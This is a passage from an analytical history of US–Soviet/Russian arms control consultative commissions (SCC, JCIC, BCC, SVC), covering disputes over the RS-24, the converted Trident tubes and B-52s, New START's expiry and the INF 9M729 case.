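The administration kept the commission, but in September 1986 the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 243* (1986) reorganised the American side, giving each participating agency a seat. Graybeal, the former American commissioner, and the arms control analyst Michael Krepon had already identified disagreement among those agencies as a cause of paralysis. They argued that the commissioner was not free to suggest a solution in Geneva if officials in Washington could not agree on one. *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon, 1988) acknowledged that the commission had not resolved disputes such as Krasnoyarsk, and that these had contributed to Reagan's decision to abandon the SALT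 limits.

The best evidence of neglect comes from the air-defence radars. In December 1985, six months after the SCC's new rule on these radars took effect, the administration told Congress that the Soviets had probably violated the treaty on this point, and did not mention the rule. The Arms Control Association called this a prime example of making public charges about matters the commission could resolve or had already resolved.

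Duffy's account of the SS-25 also supports the charge of neglect. The Americans could have explained what they counted as throw-weight, and the Soviets could have supplied the weights of the disputed parts. The Soviets might have refused, or the figures might have proved the Americans right, but neither government seriously tried to exchange this information.

Perle's argument is stronger for Krasnoyarsk. Ellis presented a detailed case at the start, and Moscow answered with a false story that it maintained for years, so more meetings would probably not have helped without outside pressure. But abandoning the SALT limits was a poor way to apply that pressure. The Soviets kept their SS-25s, and neither side still had to observe the old ceilings. Holding back START worked better because Gorbachev wanted that treaty.

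## Bringing new missiles under START and New START

The dispute over the SS-25 had lasted longer because only Moscow knew what its missiles weighed, and START fixed this weakness. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* required each side to declare its missiles' technical data and let inspectors check it. Each side also had to broadcast the measurements from its missile tests and hand over recordings, with exceptions for at most eleven flights a year. When the two sides disagreed about a new missile, they could therefore start from shared figures and concentrate on how the treaty classified it.

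### How START counted a new type

START permitted modernisation, so neither side needed the other's consent to develop a new type of ICBM. The developer notified the other side and tested the missile as a prototype, which it had to keep away from maintenance facilities at operational bases. It also had to exhibit a missile of each type, along with any mobile launcher, so that inspectors could compare both with the declared data. Some missiles were carried in and fired from a tube called a launch canister, and each type's canisters had to be distinguishable from other types' canisters. A missile came under the treaty's limits when it first left the factory.

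START attributed a number of warheads to each missile type and counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that many, instead of counting the warheads on each missile. For a new type, this was the largest number of warheads in any flight test, including any whose release was only simulated.

A second rule stopped countries from testing a missile with a few warheads and adding more later. The parties took 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, and rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,210 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 100 kilograms would count as carrying at least four warheads (484 ÷ 100 = 4.84), even if its owner had tested it with only three.

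This formula might not suit a missile with a "fundamentally new" front section, so the JCIC had to agree whether to apply it. Until the commission did so, the missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads with which it had been tested, and each side could have no more than two such types. The warheads would therefore be counted even if the commission deadlocked.

### Was the RS-24 new?

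In the early 2000s Russia had two single-warhead ICBMs, the Topol (which the Americans called the SS-25) and its successor, the Topol-M, which was the only ICBM still in production. Russia's older multiple-warhead missiles were wearing out, and it wanted to replace their warheads by putting several on each Topol-M. But Article V of START banned any increase in the number of warheads attributed to an existing type of missile. On 29 May 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with a new front section and called it a new missile, the RS-24 or Yars.

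Under START, which set wider margins than SALT II's five per cent rule, a missile was a new type if it differed from every previously declared type in at least one of the ways in the table. The figures come from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2007), a website run by Pavel Podvig, which took the dimensions and launch weights from START's data exchange. The throw-weights are approximate.

| Characteristic | Change needed for a new type | Topol | Topol-M | Actual change |
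|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | 3 | 3 | None |
| Type of fuel | Any | Solid | Solid | None |
| Launch weight | 10% | 45.1 tonnes | 47.2 tonnes | +4.7% |
| Length without front section | 10% | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | −3.2% |
| Length of first stage, as measured for this test | 10% | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −6.8% |
| Diameter of first stage | 5% | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% |
| Throw-weight | 21% more, if the first stage's length also changed by 5% | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% |

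The Topol-M failed every test for a new type, the last by about one percentage point. Podvig thought this was deliberate and that the definition had been meant to let Russia present the Topol-M as a variant of the Topol. In the 1980s Moscow had defended the Topol itself as a version of an older missile. Now it needed the RS-24, which was almost identical to the Topol-M, to count as new.

Whether the RS-24 qualified as a new type depended on which missile the parties compared it with. Its first stage already differed enough in length from the Topol's, so it needed only a throw-weight of 1,210 kilograms, less than one per cent more than the Topol-M's. It could not qualify by comparison with the Topol-M, because the two first stages were apparently the same. American practice gave some support to comparing it with the Topol. In an earlier JCIC statement about measuring canisters, published by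 the U.S. Department of Defense, the American representative had listed the Topol-M, under its Russian designation RS-12M Variant 2, as a variant of the SS-25, as the United States called the Topol.

Russia could also put off the question. It did not have to declare a prototype's throw-weight or number of warheads until it had tested the missile 20 times or deployed it. After the second test, on 25 December 2007, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported that the commander of Russia's missile forces expected to need about five more tests and three years before deployment. On that schedule, the RS-24 would still be a prototype when START was due to expire on 5 December 2009.

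### Red paint at Votkinsk

The JCIC took up two practical problems. The first was that Russia had converted a Topol-M test launcher to fire the RS-24, and START required the commission to agree on how to convert a mobile launcher for a different type of missile. The second was that American monitors at the gate of the Votkinsk factory, which made both missiles, needed to tell the two missiles' canisters apart.

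The two governments settled both points in coordinated statements at the end of the commission's 31st session. The texts are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXXI* (2007), dated 5 December, about six months after the first test. Russia declared that it had converted the launcher by replacing cables and boxes of launch equipment. It said it would mark the launcher with paint or something similar, send the United States a photograph of the marking, list the launcher in the treaty's data exchange and let inspectors see it at the Plesetsk test range. It would also count the launcher under START's limit on test launchers.

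An RS-24 canister would leave the Votkinsk factory with a removable section, painted red, on its front end and a four-digit number on its left side. The United States accepted that its monitors could identify the canisters by these features without extra procedures.

This solved the identification problem for a missile under test. Podvig and Woolf explain that a new type would normally have functional differences that inspectors could observe. The RS-24 had none, so the two sides used paint to identify it. The statements did not establish that the RS-24 was a new type or how many warheads it would carry, and they covered only the prototype and one launcher. Russia had still not given the figures that START's definition required.

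Podvig and Woolf cite the episode as a success for consultation, but they also write that the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. Washington apparently made a political decision not to treat the missile as a compliance problem. Podvig had suggested a reason in 2007, which was that the American government did not intend to extend START anyway.

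Russia had a better legal case than the word "violation" suggests. START allowed new types, the rule on prototypes was part of the treaty, and comparison with the Topol was at least defensible. But the ban on extra warheads would have little effect if a country could avoid it by renaming a missile it already had. The commission adapted the inspection procedures, and the two governments tolerated an evasion of the warhead rule. They could agree because neither expected the consequences under START to last long.

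New START's negotiators then solved the problem, which the JCIC had only postponed, by removing the rule. The parties now counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile instead of attributing a number to each type, so Russia could put several on an RS-24 if it stayed within the overall limit of 1,550.

### Avangard and Sarmat

New types still came under New START automatically. The American government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, explains that a new missile became subject to it when the missile first left its factory. If the missile used solid fuel, the owner had to give 48 hours' notice, which helped the other side follow it by satellite. Exhibitions and distinguishable canisters remained part of the procedure.

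In March 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled several long-range nuclear weapons, two of which fitted this procedure. The Sarmat is a large ICBM. The Avangard is a glider that an ICBM carries up and releases to fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *Foreign Ministry* that Vladimir Leontyev, an arms control official at the Russian foreign ministry, addressed both weapons on 1 November 2019. He said that the Sarmat could enter the treaty as a new type of ICBM, through a procedure that ran from the first prototype to acceptance into service, and that the Avangard was an optional warhead for an ICBM that the treaty already covered.

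Russia showed the Avangard to American inspectors on 24–26 November 2019, according to a Russian defence ministry statement quoted in *Moscow Sends Warning on New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2019). Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported in a headline that the showing was meant "to maintain viability" of the treaty. About a month later, on 27 December, it reported that the weapon had begun combat duty. The two governments did not need to agree on a definition of a glider because the treaty already covered the rocket that carried it.

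The Sarmat took longer to bring under New START. On 17 April 2020, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told the American secretary of state that the treaty could cover two of the new weapons, which his deputy identified that day as the Sarmat and the Avangard. When Russia flight-tested the Sarmat in April 2022, the Pentagon confirmed that Russia had "properly notified" the United States under the treaty. There appears to be no public record of Russia exhibiting the missile to American inspectors.

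A ballistic missile follows an unpowered arc for most of its flight, whereas a glider drops back into the atmosphere early and uses lift to stay up. The treaty's definitions might therefore not have covered a glider if Russia had put it on a rocket that was not already an accountable ICBM.

### The clause on new kinds

The other three weapons fitted none of the treaty's categories as Russia planned to deploy them. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from the MiG-31 fighter, which is not a heavy bomber.

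That left Article V's clause on new kinds of weapon, which let a party raise such a weapon in the BCC but not make the other side delay deploying it. The American commentary spells out the duty to try to resolve a dispute only for non-nuclear weapons, though it would be odd if the duty were weaker for nuclear ones. START had gone somewhat further by requiring its parties to notify each other about new kinds of weapon.

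The United States had helped to keep the newer clause narrow. During the negotiations it told the Russians that it would not regard future long-range non-nuclear weapons as "new kinds" if they fell outside the treaty's existing definitions. It was protecting its own plans, and its position showed how a government could use the clause's vagueness to exempt weapons it wanted to keep.

Moscow consistently held that New START did not cover its three weapons. TASS reported that in April 2019 its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, told an Arms Control Association meeting that the new arms were "not a subject matter of the treaty" and offered to discuss them in separate talks on strategic stability. Leontyev said in November that Kinzhal, Burevestnik and Poseidon could be brought under New START only by amending it, and that Russia would then present its own list of American weapons. The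 Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) gives another Russian argument, that some of the systems did not meet the treaty's definitions of deployed missile launchers or heavy bombers.

This argument explained why the weapons did not count automatically, but it was a poor reason to keep them out of the BCC, because the negotiators had written the clause for weapons that met none of the definitions. Moscow had a stronger case when it asked for an amendment. The BCC could not change substantive obligations, and it would have been hard to argue that a limit on nuclear-powered torpedoes did not change them.

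It is unclear whether the United States ever formally used the clause. In May 2019 the American official Andrea Thompson told senators that experts from the two countries had begun discussing the weapons, but she did not say whether they were meeting in the BCC. The commission met on 6–13 November, but Reif and Bugos could not establish whether it discussed the weapons. It did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. Topychkanov writes in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament* that the Americans raised their questions that year through diplomatic channels.

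### Counting first and negotiating later

Vaddi and Acton (2020) argued in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* that using the clause would almost certainly have ended in deadlock. The parties would have had to agree first on whether the treaty covered a weapon, and then on how.

They proposed that a future treaty should count new kinds of weapons automatically. A weapon would qualify if it had strategic range, the treaty did not already count it, neither side had deployed it before the treaty entered into force, and the parties had not exempted it. The country that owned it would have to report when each unit left the factory and where it was deployed. The commission would negotiate only the remaining details, such as exhibitions and inspections, and its agreements would bind both countries without another ratification.

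An agreed statement would give examples of weapons that count as new kinds and weapons that do not. Ground-launched intercontinental nuclear cruise missiles would count, as would air-launched ballistic missiles with ranges above 4,500 kilometres. Vaddi and Acton chose that figure because a fighter that can fly 1,000 kilometres from its base and return could use such a missile to strike a target 5,500 kilometres from the base, the usual threshold for an intercontinental missile. Non-nuclear cruise missiles would not count. Each side would also declare every year which systems under development might be new kinds, and when it expected to deploy them.

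The treaty would set specific rules for known weapons. It would count Poseidon under a named category, nuclear-powered torpedoes, ban nuclear-powered cruise missiles such as Burevestnik, and restrict which aircraft could carry Kinzhal. The clause would then apply only to weapons that emerged after the negotiations, so neither side could use it to reopen an argument it had lost.

One objection is that no state will accept limits on weapons it has not yet imagined, especially if it expects to lead in building them. Vaddi and Acton expected Russia to insist that the clause cover non-nuclear weapons, and the United States to fear that Russia would use it against American conventional forces. The American reservation about non-nuclear systems in 2010 and Leontyev's threat of a counter-list in 2019 suggest that these concerns would be hard to overcome.

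But the objection is too strong as a general rule. Both governments had already agreed to count new types of ICBM before anyone had designed them. START also banned whole classes of weapon, including launchers on the seabed and all air-to-surface ballistic missiles. The ban on air-to-surface ballistic missiles would have covered Kinzhal if New START had kept it. Vaddi and Acton's automatic rule would be milder than a ban, since a country could still deploy a new weapon if it stayed within the overall limits.

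The parties could predict roughly what a new ICBM would do, but a clause based mainly on range might cover a weapon whose military uses nobody had yet worked out. A government worried about this would probably ask for a long list of exemptions. Negotiators would then have to name future weapons one by one, which the clause was meant to avoid.

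## Inspections, converted weapons and the end of New START's commission

The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) never announced a decision on new kinds of weapon, but its delegates did much work on inspections and shared data. They signed eight agreements between 2012 and 2017, beginning with *Agreement Number 1* (2012).

| No. | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2012 | How to demonstrate equipment for playing back telemetry |
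| 2 | February 2012 | Which part of a missile's flight the shared telemetry must cover |
| 3 | September 2012 | Each side's right to buy the other's playback equipment |
| 4 | September 2012 | Seals that reveal tampering with stored radiation detectors |
| 5 | February 2014 | Checking the cover on Trident II missiles during warhead inspections |
| 6 | October 2015 | A new deadline for the yearly telemetry talks |
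| 7 | April 2017 | New American radiation detectors, and control over access to detectors |
| 8 | October 2017 | Dates for two data updates in 2018 |

Half of these concerned telemetry, and some were very detailed. The list of playback equipment that Russia could buy from the United States included a keyboard, a mouse and two cables. The treaty let the two sides exchange recordings from an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and left the number to the commission. A photograph published as *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) shows the heads of delegation, John Ordway and Vladimir Leontyev, signing that year's decision in Geneva. Every *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* that the commission issued from 2012 to 2019 set the number at one launch by each side. The treaty's telemetry annex, which the U.S. Department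 of Defense has published, then gave the governments 60 days to hand over the recordings.

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, wrote in 2020 that the United States did not need these telemetry recordings to check the warhead limit, because inspectors could count warheads on the missiles. *The Death of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2023) quotes her to show how much the treaty relied on inspections. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, is a critic of the treaty but agrees with her on this point.

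New START allowed 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). In up to ten of them, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads under a cover that hid their details. The Russians wanted to confirm that the Americans had fitted the cover on the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, the same way as in a 2005 demonstration in Georgia. Under the 2014 agreement, the Americans measured the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor twice, and the inspectors averaged the two readings. The average had to be within 3 centimetres of 23 centimetres for one type of cover and of 24 centimetres for the other.

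The 2017 agreement on radiation detectors came closest to updating the treaty for new equipment. It rewrote the entry for American detectors in an annex to the Protocol and required inspectors to take home any detector found to measure anything except neutrons, since other radiation can reveal how a warhead is built. The delegates let inspectors bring any commercial tamper seal that both countries could buy, rather than choose from a fixed list, if their government first named the model in a standard message, Format 43. The host had 30 days to consent or explain a refusal. If no standard message suited what a government had to report, it could send a general notice or raise the matter in the BCC, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

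Each government both hosted and conducted inspections, so it had reason to propose rules it could accept in either role. The commission's longest dispute was harder to settle because only the United States had something to give up.

### The Trident tubes and the B-52s

New START capped missile launchers and heavy bombers at 800, including launchers with no missile in them. The United States met that limit by the deadline of 5 February 2018, partly by converting weapons instead of scrapping them. It disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, or 56 tubes, and made 41 B-52H bombers non-nuclear. Russia did not accept that the converted weapons no longer counted. By its reasoning, including them would raise the declared US total from 800 to 897.

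Under the Protocol, a converted weapon stopped counting toward the treaty's limits once its owner had made it incapable of launching ballistic missiles or carrying nuclear arms, in a way the other side could confirm. The owner had to exhibit the first converted item of each type, and inspectors could check others later. Russia objected that the American conversions were reversible and that it therefore could not confirm that the tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles or that the bombers could no longer carry nuclear arms. The American government maintained that its procedures met the treaty's standard.

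Each side could base an argument on the wording. "Incapable" can describe a weapon's condition on the day of an inspection, even if the conversion could later be reversed. But the Protocol also required that the other side be able to confirm the result, and Russia said it could not. In 1974 the SCC had addressed the same concern about dismantled silos by requiring that reactivating a silo take about as long as building a new one. New START set no such standard for converted tubes or bombers.

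American senators had foreseen a similar problem with Russian weapons. Their resolution of ratification required the president each year either to certify that conversion procedures had left no ambiguities that could defeat the treaty's purpose or to list any Russian procedure that remained ambiguous.

Schneider writes that Russia's demands would have forced the United States to give up several Trident submarines and most of its nuclear bombers, or a comparable number of ICBMs. That is roughly right if the Americans had to retire other weapons to make room for the 97 converted tubes and bombers. Converting them more thoroughly would presumably have meant giving up much less, though it would also have made them harder to restore if the treaty collapsed. In November 2022 Gottemoeller defended the American procedures as compliant but, by Schneider's account, suggested that Washington would address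 a list of changes Russia wanted. The public record contains little about earlier American offers because the commission's discussions were confidential.

More sessions did not resolve the dispute because the delegates disagreed about how difficult it had to be to reverse a conversion, rather than lacking facts. Under the consensus rule, neither side could impose an answer. Both governments could also tolerate delay. The United States continued to declare totals within the limit, and Russia kept a grievance it could raise in response to American complaints.

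### From a pause to a suspension

In early 2020, the United States and Russia stopped inspections because of the pandemic. On 3 February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years without changing its text, so the dispute over converted weapons remained unresolved. The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) met for the last time later that year.

The American government says it was ready to receive Russian inspectors from June 2022. That August Russia refused an American inspection, and on 8 August it exempted all its sites from inspection, using a clause meant for exceptional cases. In its notice, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Russia complained that Western sanctions had ended normal flights to the United States, closed allied airspace to its inspectors' aircraft and made transit visas harder to get. American inspectors faced no such obstacles. Russia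 also cited the number of COVID-19 cases in the United States, promised that the exemption was temporary and called the treaty a very important instrument for stability.

The complaint about travel was specific enough for the two governments to address. The health argument was weaker. Schneider remarks that the pandemic had not stopped Russia from invading Ukraine that February.

The commission was due to discuss inspections in Cairo at the end of November 2022. A few days earlier, Gottemoeller wrote that negotiations had "quietly born fruit" and that the meeting could restart inspections. Russia then called the meeting off. It described this as a postponement, but the two sides never set another date.

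In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance. On 3 February the NATO allies backed this finding, citing Russia's refusal to allow inspections and to convene the BCC in time. Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation, though not withdrawing. He said that Western governments wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia and still have access to its nuclear sites. He added that Russia would not discuss a return until it knew how to account for the French and British arsenals. Russia sent formal notice on 28 February and stopped supplying data the same day.

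The United States proposed an emergency session of the BCC in March, and Russia promptly refused, citing the suspension. Washington responded in stages with what it called lawful and reversible countermeasures. It withheld its half-yearly data on 30 March. On 1 June it stopped sending most notices about the movement and status of its weapons, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and announced that it would not provide telemetry. It still gave warning of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

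### What the duty to meet was worth

The Protocol required at least two sessions a year unless the parties agreed otherwise, so Russia's refusal to meet was easy to establish without technical intelligence. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024 lists the missed sessions as a separate violation and attributes it solely to Russia.

A proven violation gave Washington better legal grounds for retaliation, but the retaliation put little pressure on Russia. Russia had announced no inspection visits since 25 February 2020, so cancelling its inspectors' visas had little practical effect. Losing American data and notices probably mattered more, but Russia had been the first to give up that exchange. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the Americans had been able to hold back a new treaty that Gorbachev wanted. In 2023 they had nothing comparable to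 offer or withhold within New START, and Russian officials made any return to the treaty conditional on American policy on Ukraine.

The two governments also disagreed about whether the duty still applied. The United States held that the suspension was invalid and that Russia remained bound. The treaty provides for withdrawal but not for suspension. Russia relied on the wider law of treaties, under which a material breach by one side can justify suspension by the other. In a statement in Geneva on 6 February 2026, Russia cited Western support for Ukrainian strikes on strategic bases declared under the treaty, American missile defences, and the "unresolved claim" about converted weapons.

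Most of that case rests on the treaty's preamble, which refers to mutual trust and indivisible security but sets no precise duties. The complaint about conversions was legally stronger because it concerned the limits themselves. But it was probably not Russia's main motive, since Russia had agreed to extend the treaty while the complaint was still open. Still, the commission left the dispute unsettled for years, which gave Russia an argument to use when relations collapsed for other reasons.

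The loss of inspections did more damage than the loss of the commission's meetings. START attributed a set number of warheads to each type of missile, so counting missiles by satellite also gave a warhead total. New START had no such rule for missiles, so the United States depended on declarations and inspections. Schneider argues that Russia could have added warheads to its missiles since 2020 with little risk of detection, and that it probably has. He relies partly on remarks by Russian commanders, such as repeated claims of about 400 ICBMs on duty, roughly a hundred more than the declared totals allow.

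The State Department, which had access to intelligence, reached a milder conclusion. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It acknowledged that inspections and data would have reduced this uncertainty but not removed it. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would respect the limits but declined to discuss the American concern.

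The treaty might have depended less on the commission if it had set a default for exchanging telemetry. The delegates had agreed eight years in a row to exchange telemetry from one launch per country, so the treaty could have made one launch the rule unless they chose another number. The exchange could then have continued without a meeting. But this default would have helped only until February 2023, when Russia also stopped sending notices that had never depended on the commission.

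### No treaty and no commission

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He did not propose to restore inspections or the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). The United States did not accept, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, but both governments could still have promised to observe the limits.

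The next day, the American delegation argued at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense while China was expanding its arsenal without limits. It also objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or new systems such as the Poseidon torpedo. The delegation said the United States retained "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use to expand its forces. It did not mention the converted tubes and bombers, but the remark shows why a rival might care how easily a country can return weapons to service.

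Russia answered that neither country now had any obligations under the treaty. It wanted relations to improve before new talks began, and it wanted Britain and France to join any multilateral talks. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Washington had refused a dialogue under current conditions.

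The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

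The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (December 2026) called the result useful but "woefully insufficient". It noted that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear discussions since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. As of December, no negotiations were under way on a successor to New START, either between Washington and Moscow or with China. The Shenzhen declaration does not mention inspections or shared data, and it creates no permanent body where governments could bring complaints.

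## Sharing evidence about a suspect missile: the INF Treaty commission and the 9M729

New START inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty's commission stopped meeting the year after. The INF Treaty had had neither inspections nor commission meetings for about a decade when its worst dispute began. In 2013 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it, and the two governments still had not agreed on the basic facts when the treaty ended in 2019. The treaty's Special Verification Commission (SVC) had once settled practical questions quickly, but neither government brought this dispute to it until November 2016.

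### Fifteen busy years

The SVC opened its first session on 6 June 1988, five days after the treaty entered into force. According to an official history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the delegates agreed to provisionally apply the inspection procedures that experts had drafted that spring, so inspectors could start on time. Inspectors carried out more than 200 inspections while the delegates in Geneva were still negotiating the commission's own rules, which they signed in December. The talks were to be confidential, but documents recording their results were not, unless both sides decided otherwise.

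The SVC's most important product was a long agreement of December 1989, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. Much of it dealt with small obstacles that inspectors had met. For example, inspectors at the factory that had made launchers for the Soviet SS-20 missile needed a way to recognise one, so the two sides agreed that an SS-20 launcher had six axles. The delegates also allowed new ways of destroying the front sections of some missiles, such as cutting them in two lengthwise. If the hosts objected to a piece of inspection equipment and the inspectors could not persuade them, the inspectors left it behind and both team leaders reported the dispute to their governments in writing.

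After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States treated twelve former Soviet republics as successors under the treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, though only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took an active part. At the commission's 21st session, in autumn 1998, these four and the United States signed seven agreements, most of them to help the treaty work with more than two members, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Implementation Agreements* (1998).

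By then the parties had long since destroyed the 2,692 missiles they had listed in 1987. Inspectors were mainly checking that nobody was making more. The Votkinsk factory, for instance, had produced the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that American monitors had to be sure no SS-20 left the plant inside the slightly larger SS-25.

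The treaty had no end date, but its Article XI (Reagan Library, 1987) allowed these inspections for only 13 years, and they ended in May 2001. Unlike the SCC and the BCC, the SVC met only at a party's request. It held its 29th session in 2003, and no party requested another for 13 years.

*Russia Takes Part in First INF Treaty Commission Meeting Since 2003* (2016), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, says that the SVC's work wound down because the treaty had achieved its aims. It had done so for the missiles of the 1980s, but Podvig and Woolf note that Russia had complained in 2000 and 2001 about American target missiles and armed drones, and it was still making both complaints in 2016.

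### How far can a cruise missile fly?

Article VII defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance to which its owner had tested it. A cruise missile's range was the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the earth's surface. An observer can establish a ballistic missile's range from test records but has to judge how far a cruise missile could fly.

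That judgement is difficult, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) explains. A cruise missile flies like an aircraft and can turn, so its range depends on its altitude and route. One flight shows only a minimum range. To estimate the maximum, analysts also need to know the missile's weight and how much fuel it can hold.

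Article VII did not specify whether a missile's "standard design mode" meant the fuel that the factory normally supplied or all the fuel that would fit. For example, a missile that burned 0.2 kilograms of fuel per kilometre would fly 480 kilometres on a factory load of 96 kilograms, just inside the treaty's limit of 500. If its tank could hold 300 kilograms, it could fly roughly 1,500 kilometres when full.

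The treaty also did not limit sea-launched or air-launched missiles, whatever their range. Engineers often prefer to test such missiles from land because it is cheaper than using a ship and data are easier to collect. Article VII allowed this if the missile was not meant for use on land. The launcher had to be fixed in place at a test site, used only for tests and different in appearance from launchers for ground-based missiles.

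The treaty therefore allowed two kinds of cruise missile test. A country could fire a missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed test launcher if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. It could also fire a missile from a truck if the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. A country that used the same missile in both tests would have a banned weapon without ever testing it at long range from a truck.

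In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the American director of national intelligence, described how Russia had developed the 9M729. His statement, published by his office as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, says that the Novator design bureau probably began developing the missile by the mid-2000s and finished testing it by 2015. According to Coats, the bureau first tested it to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 from a mobile one. He thought the Russians had counted on tests of similar, permitted missiles at the same site to hide what they were doing.

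If Russia had always meant the 9M729 for use on land, the long-range tests were illegal from the start. But observers could not see what Russia intended, just as satellites in the 1970s could not show why a radar at Sary Shagan was switched on. The treaty also required no notice before the launch of a long-range cruise missile from a test launcher on land, though it required ten days' notice for a research rocket with a banned range.

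This helps to explain why the United States was slow to object. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in late 2015 that the United States had known since 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile. It learned only later during the tests that the missile was ground-launched. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which was before the Senate in 2010. The rule on test launchers offers an innocent explanation for why officials waited until 2011 to begin briefing Congress, but not for why they waited until 2013 to ask Russia about the missile.

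### Three years outside the commission

The table is based on the 2017 edition and August 2019 update of the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | US officials raise the missile with Russia |
| July 2014 | US publicly finds Russia in violation; Obama writes to Putin |
| 15–16 November 2016 | SVC meets for the first time since 2003 |
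| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile, by American accounts |
| Late November 2017 | US names the missile as the 9M729 |
| 12–14 December 2017 | SVC meets again |
| 20 October 2018 | Trump announces that the US will leave the treaty |
| Late November 2018 | Coats describes the two kinds of test |
| 4 December 2018 | US declares a material breach and gives Russia 60 days |
| 15 January 2019 | Talks in Geneva fail |
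| 23 January 2019 | Russia displays the missile's canister and launcher |
| 2 February 2019 | US gives six months' notice; both sides announce that they are suspending the treaty |
| 2 August 2019 | US withdrawal takes effect and the treaty ends |

Either government could have called a session of the SVC in 2013. The United States preferred to raise the matter in direct, high-level talks, according to Reif (2016), *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*. Russia did not call a session either, although it had its own complaints. When the United States eventually asked for one, Mikhail Ulyanov, the Russian foreign ministry's head of arms control, welcomed it and said he would raise three subjects.

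Delegates from all five active parties attended the November 2016 session in Geneva, according to the U.S. State Department's brief notice, *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016). *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) reports that the department would not add to the notice. By American accounts, Russia deployed the 9M729 in December 2016. After the December 2017 session, the participants agreed that the treaty was important, but Russia still denied having tested the missile to a banned range.

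Podvig and Woolf think keeping the dispute out of the SVC for so long hindered a constructive discussion. It certainly wasted time, because Russia finished testing the missile in those years. But the two sides met more than 30 times in nearly six years, by the White House's count. Experts in Geneva would have needed technical details to discuss, and Washington was withholding the most important ones.

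### Accusing a missile without naming it

In April 2017 the State Department listed the information it had given Russia. Arms Control Today's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017) reports that the list included the Russian name for the launcher's chassis, the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. The department had also told Russia which two missiles it was not complaining about. The Russian foreign ministry replied that it had received only "odd bits and pieces of signals".

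That reply is hard to believe, because a government that knows the chassis, the manufacturers and the test site can work out which missile the other side means. Podvig and Woolf consider it virtually certain that Russia did so. But they also point out that the Americans had not formally named the missile or explained how it broke the treaty. This let Russia deny the charge without discussing any particular missile.

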